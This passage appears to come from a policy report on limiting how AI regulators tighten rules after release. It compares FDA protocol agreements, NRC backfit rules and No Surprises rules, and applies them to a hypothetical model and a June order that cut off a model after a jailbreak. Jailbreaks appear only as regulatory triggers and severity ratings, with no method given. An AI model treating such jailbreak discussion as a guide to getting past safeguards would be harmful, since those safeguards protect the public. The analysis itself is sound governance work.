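Winstar's lead opinion suggests one way to do this, citing the traditional assumption that general rules help to prevent officials from unfairly burdening or benefiting a few. If the agency has to apply a new threshold to every model with similar abilities, it can still respond to a new attack on the day it learns of it. But an official who wanted to hurt Halden would have to impose the same threshold on Halden's competitors, who would object too. The requirement would also protect the agency's staff.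 If a minister wanted one company punished, they could point to the others that the order would affect. The requirement works less well when only one model has reached a dangerous level, as officials believed of Mythos in June, because the rule then applies to only one company.

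## Which rules from other fields limit later changes, and would they work for AI?

Some American regulators have accepted limits on their discretion that are more detailed than a duty to treat similar companies alike. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done so for drug trials, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for power plants, and the federal wildlife agencies for land where endangered species live. All of them can still change their requirements in response to a serious danger, but they have to justify the change and sometimes pay for it. The nuclear rule fits AI best because it lets officials act first in an emergency and explain afterwards.

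### Drug trials

A large drug trial can take years, so a company could lose a great deal if the FDA decided halfway through that the trial was measuring the wrong thing. Since 1997 a company has been able to ask for a Special Protocol Assessment, in which it agrees the design of a trial with the FDA before the trial begins. Under the FDA's guidance, *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), an agreement covers the critical elements, such as who may take part, the dose, what the trial will measure and how the company will analyse the results. The FDA aims to answer within 45 days, but it doesn't promise to approve the drug. For Heron, the equivalent would be an agreement on the 1,000 test requests and on what counts as a block, but not on whether 950 blocks are enough.

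Once the trial has begun, the law allows only two ways to change the agreement. The company can consent in writing, or the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug can decide that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging its safety or effectiveness has emerged since the trial began. The guidance's examples include new data that cast doubt on the agreed measure, a safety concern about similar drugs, and a "paradigm shift" in how doctors treat the disease. Before deciding, the director has to notify the company in writing, give reasons and offer a meeting. The company can have another meeting afterwards and then appeal. The guidance provides no compensation, so the company bears the cost of a trial that no longer counts.

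The Amarin case shows how this can go wrong for a company. Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified omega-3 fatty acid, which the FDA approved in July 2012 for people with very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin also wanted to sell it to people with moderately high triglycerides who were already taking statins, and it agreed with the FDA on the design of a trial called ANCHOR. Curtis Rosebraugh, an FDA official, said in a court declaration that the trial used triglycerides as a surrogate, a measurable stand-in for the risk of heart attacks and similar events.

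Amarin reported in 2011 that the trial had met its main goal. In October 2013 the FDA rescinded the agreement because it no longer considered a change in triglycerides enough to show that a drug reduced cardiovascular risk in these patients, according to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013). Amarin's shares fell 15 per cent in early after-hours trading. FDAnews' *FDA Pulls Amarin’s SPA for Vascepa Trial, Casting Further Doubt on sNDA* (2013) called the decision a surprise, although a panel of advisers had already voted against the company that month and Amarin had cut staff.

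Amarin argued that the advisers would have favoured approval if the FDA had asked them about the use the agreement covered. The review division refused to reinstate the agreement but, according to Amarin (2014), accepted that the evidence supported testing whether Vascepa reduced major cardiovascular events. BioCentury's *Vascepa icosapent ethyl regulatory update* reports that the FDA's Office of New Drugs then rejected a further appeal, more than half a year after the original decision.

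Amarin was already running a trial, REDUCE-IT, to answer that question. *The Road to Approval* reports that the trial randomly assigned 8,179 people to Vascepa or a placebo. Over a median of 4.9 years, 17.2 per cent of those on Vascepa died of cardiovascular causes or had another event the trial counted, such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 22.0 per cent of those on the placebo. The FDA then approved the drug for reducing cardiovascular risk in certain high-risk patients, according to *Effect of statin add-on therapy on cardiovascular mortality*. The approval came in 2019, six years after the FDA had rescinded the agreement.

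The drug worked, but the FDA may still have been right about the measure. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, a review, notes that the benefit was greater than the modest fall in triglycerides would explain, and warns against assuming that other ways of lowering triglycerides help too. *Cardiovascular Diseases and Marine Oils* points out that the placebo in REDUCE-IT was mineral oil. Critics suspect that the oil did some harm, which would make Vascepa look better than it is.

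The FDA's main drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1 per cent. But that rate doesn't show how many companies decided that an agreement wasn't worth having. BIO, the biotechnology trade association, complained that the grounds for rescission were open to interpretation and might discourage companies from seeking agreements. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Special Protocol Assessment Draft Guidance Adds Biosimilars*, the FDA first clarified when it might rescind an agreement in a 2016 draft revision of its guidance. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* stresses that the agency can rescind an agreement even when the company has followed the plan and the trial has succeeded.

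### Nuclear power plants

A nuclear plant runs for decades, and changing a finished reactor costs its owner much more than changing a drawing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore limits "backfits", which are new requirements for a plant that already has its permit or licence. Under the regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Backfitting*, a backfit can also result from a new interpretation of an old rule, so the NRC can't avoid the limits by claiming the rule always meant what its staff now say.

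For an ordinary backfit, the NRC must show in a written analysis that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection and that this increase justifies the cost to the plant. It considers factors including the cost of downtime and whether added complexity could create new safety problems. If the change meets this test, the plant's owner pays for it.

The NRC doesn't have to meet this test if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, if it is redefining what counts as adequate, or if the plant is breaking its licence or an existing rule. It still has to document its reasons and explain why the exception applies, but it may do this afterwards if it has to act immediately. The owner can ordinarily choose how to comply.

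The NRC says the process ensures "discipline, predictability, and optimal use" of NRC and plant resources. Critics worried that it would put money before safety. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier version in 1987 because its wording could have let the NRC weigh cost even when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to rule this out.

The backfit rule's exceptions have since become its main weakness. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the NRC took a year to issue its first three orders to American plants. It treated two of them as necessary for adequate protection and exempted the third from the rule. In 2015 its staff told the owner of the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois to correct a supposed violation, which required no cost test, although the NRC had earlier accepted the company's approach. The agency's top manager reversed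 the decision the next year, but only after an appeal that took money and patience to bring.

Another weakness of the cost test is that it counts only future costs, so it would justify the kind of tightening that Kydland and Prescott warned about. In the first Heron example, the higher threshold would pass because it saved the public $35 million and cost Halden $30 million, even though the prospect of it kept Heron off the market. The requirement of a substantial gain has to prevent such changes. If the agency had to show that a change would prevent at least twice as much damage as it cost, it would need $60 million in benefits and could not raise the threshold to 990. It could still require a $30 million repair that prevented $200 million in damage.

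### Endangered species

The Endangered Species Act can stop landowners from building or logging where a protected animal lives. They can get a permit to do some harm if they follow a habitat conservation plan, for example by setting aside other land. These plans often last for decades, so landowners feared that officials would keep asking for more. In February 1998 the two federal wildlife agencies adopted the "No Surprises" rule to reassure them.

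The rule treats events differently depending on whether the parties could reasonably have anticipated them. "Changed circumstances" are events they could have anticipated, such as a fire in a fire-prone area. The landowner must carry out and pay for any response set out in the plan. If the plan doesn't mention the event, officials can't require anything further without the landowner's consent. "Unforeseen circumstances" are events that nobody could reasonably have anticipated and that seriously harm the species. If officials prove from the best available data that such an event has happened, they may adjust how the landowner carries out the existing plan, but they can't demand more land, water or money, or restrict the use of other land. The government can take further measures at its own expense.

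These protections apply only to landowners who are following their plans. As a last resort, officials can revoke a permit if continuing the permitted activity would appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery and nobody has solved the problem in time.

Landowners seem to have valued the promise. The agencies had approved 14 plans by 1992, announced the policy in 1994, and had approved more than 200 plans by the end of 1997. The government was also encouraging such plans in other ways, so the promise doesn't explain the whole increase. Scientists objected that surprises are normal in nature, and that the species would suffer if the government had no money to help. In the late 1990s a group led by the ecologist Peter Kareiva studied 43 plans in detail and found that basic data on the species were often missing. Without such data, the parties can't list the likely changes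 or agree on what to do about them.

### Would these rules have allowed the order of 12 June?

No such agreement protected Fable 5. The table assumes that Anthropic had a separate agreement modelled on each rule, with danger to the public in place of danger to a species.

| | Drug trial rule | Backfit rule | No Surprises rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could officials have cut off access on 12 June? | No, they had to offer a meeting first | Yes, if adequate protection required it | No, they could only have begun to revoke the permit |
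| What would they have had to show? | A substantial safety issue that emerged after testing began | Why adequate protection required the order | That continued use threatened grave harm and nobody had fixed the problem in time |
| When would they have had to give reasons? | Before deciding | Afterwards, if the matter was urgent | Before deciding, with 45 days for objections |
| Who would have paid? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic for planned responses, the government for further measures |

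Under the drug trial rule, Amazon's report would have been a weak reason for a change, based on the public evidence. The FDA says it will change its position only for public health concerns that it had not recognised when it made the agreement, and Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks. The officials' claim that the technique opened up the full abilities of Mythos would have been a much better reason, if they could support it. The rule would also have left the decision to the head of the team that reviewed the model. That team was presumably CAISI, whose researchers thought highly of the safeguards, according to Anthropic.

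This rule protects the design of a test, but Fable 5 was already on sale. Another part of American drug law is closer to the events of June. If an approved drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the health secretary can suspend its approval immediately, but must promptly offer the company a hearing. The secretary can't delegate this power, so it is always clear who made the decision.

Under the backfit rule, the government could have shut down both models that Friday evening. It would then have had to explain in writing why adequate protection required this, including why the order covered Mythos 5 and users in allied countries. Without the adequate-protection exception, the order would have had to pass the cost test. Cutting off hundreds of millions of users would probably have failed that test if weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic claimed. A demand for the new classifier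 might well have passed. But the rule sets no deadline for the written explanation, so an official who wanted to avoid scrutiny could delay it for months. An AI agreement would need a deadline, such as three days.

Under the No Surprises rule, a narrow jailbreak would have been a changed circumstance, because Anthropic had predicted it. The parties could have agreed in advance that the company would train a new classifier within three weeks, which is about how long it took. Officials could then have demanded little else. The rule would be dangerous in an emergency, though. A forest usually changes slowly enough for a landowner to have 45 days to object, but criminals could use a serious jailbreak on the day they learned of it.

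### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in Congress on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access before release, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model.

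The review would last 30 days, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA could extend it only once, by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect Halden from an agency that delays its decision indefinitely, a protection that Executive Order 14409 does not provide.

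Both sides could abuse the deadline. An agency that hasn't finished by day 59 may recommend something drastic to avoid losing its chance. Halden could hand over important files in the last week, or submit three models at once, hoping the testers run out of time. The clock could start only when the agency has everything it needs, but then officials could gain time by asking for one more document.

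The bill covers release and does much less to limit later restrictions. As MeriTalk describes it, nothing would stop the government from restricting a model that had passed review. Fable 5 could have completed a 60-day review and still lost its users three days after release. The bill also requires a new review when a developer deploys a model after "substantial modifications". If a repaired classifier counted as one, Halden might have to wait two months to fix a known weakness. The Commerce Department, which would write the detailed rules, could exempt changes that only strengthen safeguards, but it would have to check that developers didn't include new capabilities in those changes.

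The House has sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Intelligence Committee. It will lapse when Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for rules on frontier models but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

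### Reopener clauses based on severity

A reopener clause states in advance which events allow the parties to change an agreement. Without one, the agency has to choose between ignoring a new danger and breaking its word. The severity scales for jailbreaks could define which events qualify, as in this invented clause for Heron.

| Severity of the jailbreak | What Halden must do | What the agency may do |
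|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Record it | Nothing further |
| 2 | Repair it within 30 days | Test the repair |
| 3 | Block the affected uses within a day and repair it within 14 days | Suspend Heron if Halden misses a deadline |
| 4 | Repair it before Heron returns | Suspend Heron at once, with written reasons within three days |

Halden would know before release what each kind of failure could cost and would have good reason to spend money preventing the worst ones. The agency would not have to prove that Halden had done anything wrong.

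Whoever sets the rating has most of the power under this clause. Anthropic lists some reasons for raising a rating above the calculated score, such as that the jailbreak revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, can't be repaired soon, or is worse when combined with other known jailbreaks. But the draft allows other reasons too. An agency that wanted to suspend Heron could turn a 3 into a 4 and find a reason afterwards, so the agreement should make the list exhaustive. Halden could cheat by reporting one broad technique as five narrow ones with low scores, so the parties should rate related findings together.

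Two bills in Congress contain similar triggers for government action, but small differences in wording matter a great deal. Crowell & Moring report that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". On the public evidence, the jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have met that standard. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the other bill's power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Officials could claim this of many frontier models at any time, so a developer could hardly rely on it as a limit. Crowell & Moring describe this power more narrowly, as applying when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. That would protect developers better, but it might let the government act only after the harm was done.

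### Comparison with models already on the market

The agreement could also prevent the agency from restricting Heron for something that other available models do just as well. This would stop officials from singling out one company, or from removing a useful product when attackers can switch to another. Anthropic already uses such a comparison in deciding what Fable 5 should refuse. It tries to block the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, and is less concerned about flaws they can find.

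Comparing each new model with those already on the market could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose each new model may give attackers up to 5 per cent more help than the most helpful one available. Each step would be small, but after ten releases that each used the full increase, attackers would get 63 per cent more help than at the start. The parties could avoid this by fixing the models used for comparison on the day they sign, although that list would soon be out of date. They could also compare new models only with ones that have passed the agency's tests, but that would work badly for open models, since nobody can recall a copy that a criminal has already downloaded.

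The comparison shouldn't protect Halden if the agency restricts all the similar models at once. Otherwise, ten developers could each point to the other nine, and the agency could do nothing about a danger all their models share.

### Notice and time to repair

A promise of notice and time to repair would rule out deadlines like the 90 minutes Anthropic reportedly got in June, but allowing the same fixed period for every flaw would be a mistake. Suppose Heron is worth $1 million a day to its users and Halden together, and a repair takes 20 days. Shutting Heron down during the repair costs $20 million. If the flaw causes $200,000 of damage a day, leaving Heron online costs only $4 million, so Halden should repair it while people keep using it. If the flaw causes $3 million of damage a day, leaving Heron online costs $60 million, so the agency should shut it down. Halden can often do better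 than either option by blocking only the affected uses.

A developer may treat the repair period as permission to do nothing until the last day, so the agreement could require Halden to show progress or charge it for damage during that period. An agency could also misuse notices by sending a new one whenever Halden finishes a repair, so that customers never feel safe relying on Heron. Both sides also have to keep the notice confidential. Many security researchers similarly give software companies about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. That is probably too long for a serious jailbreak, which anyone who knows the wording can use.

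The backfit rule's provision on methods would be useful here. The agency could say what protection it wants and let Halden, which knows its own model best, decide how to provide it. Officials would then have less opportunity to demand things unrelated to the flaw.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date would let the agency promise a fixed threshold for a limited time, such as ten months, and would force both sides to replace outdated tests.

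Much depends on what happens if Halden and the agency can't agree on new terms. If Heron has to leave the market, the agency can wait until the last week and ask for whatever it likes, which brings back the hold-up problem. If the old terms simply continue, Halden has an incentive to drag out the talks. A compromise would let Heron stay on sale under the old terms for three more months but require any new model to meet the agency's current threshold. Halden might then rush out a half-finished model just before the expiry date to get the old terms, so the agency should be able to refuse those terms to any model it hasn't had time to test.

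An approaching expiry date also discourages investment. If a safeguard costs $6 million and brings Halden $1 million a month while the terms last, Halden won't build it in the last six months unless it expects to keep the benefit after renewal. Talks on new terms should therefore begin well before the old terms end.

### An independent referee

Most of these terms are open to dispute, such as whether a jailbreak rates 3 or 4. If the agency decides, Halden has little more protection than before, and if Halden decides, the agency has given up its power to respond. A referee that neither side controls could settle such questions.

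American states and members of Congress have begun to include outside reviewers in AI legislation. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to ML Strategies. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut will let its consumer protection department approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under these schemes, so a strict verifier could lose a client.

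If the agency chose and paid the referee instead, the referee might want to please the agency. The parties could agree on a list of qualified referees and draw one at random for each dispute. All developers could pay into a common fund, and the referee would receive the same fee from it whatever the result. Good evidence for this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Random selection would also help less with AI if only three or four organisations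 were qualified and all of them hoped for other work from the same developers.

LawAI's alternative is compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer would risk its own money if it underestimated a model's risks. This would help with ordinary losses, but a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer can pay, so insurers would have too little reason to worry about the worst cases. An insurer might also raise its premiums or add requirements every year. Halden would then face later tightening from a company instead of an agency, though it could at least look for another insurer.

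Secret evidence makes the referee's work harder. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. A referee does less than a tester because it only checks whether the evidence supports the rating, but it would still need clearance. It could read the classified material and announce only the rating. Halden would have to accept a decision without seeing all the reasons for it, as companies sometimes do now, but the officials who wanted the restriction would no longer make that decision.

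The referee also has to be quick. In an emergency, the agency could suspend Heron first and send its reasons to the referee within three days. The referee could then have five more days to decide. If the referee misses that deadline, Heron could return with the affected uses blocked until there is a decision. The agency would then have no reason to delay handing over its evidence, and Halden would not regain the blocked uses merely because the referee was slow.
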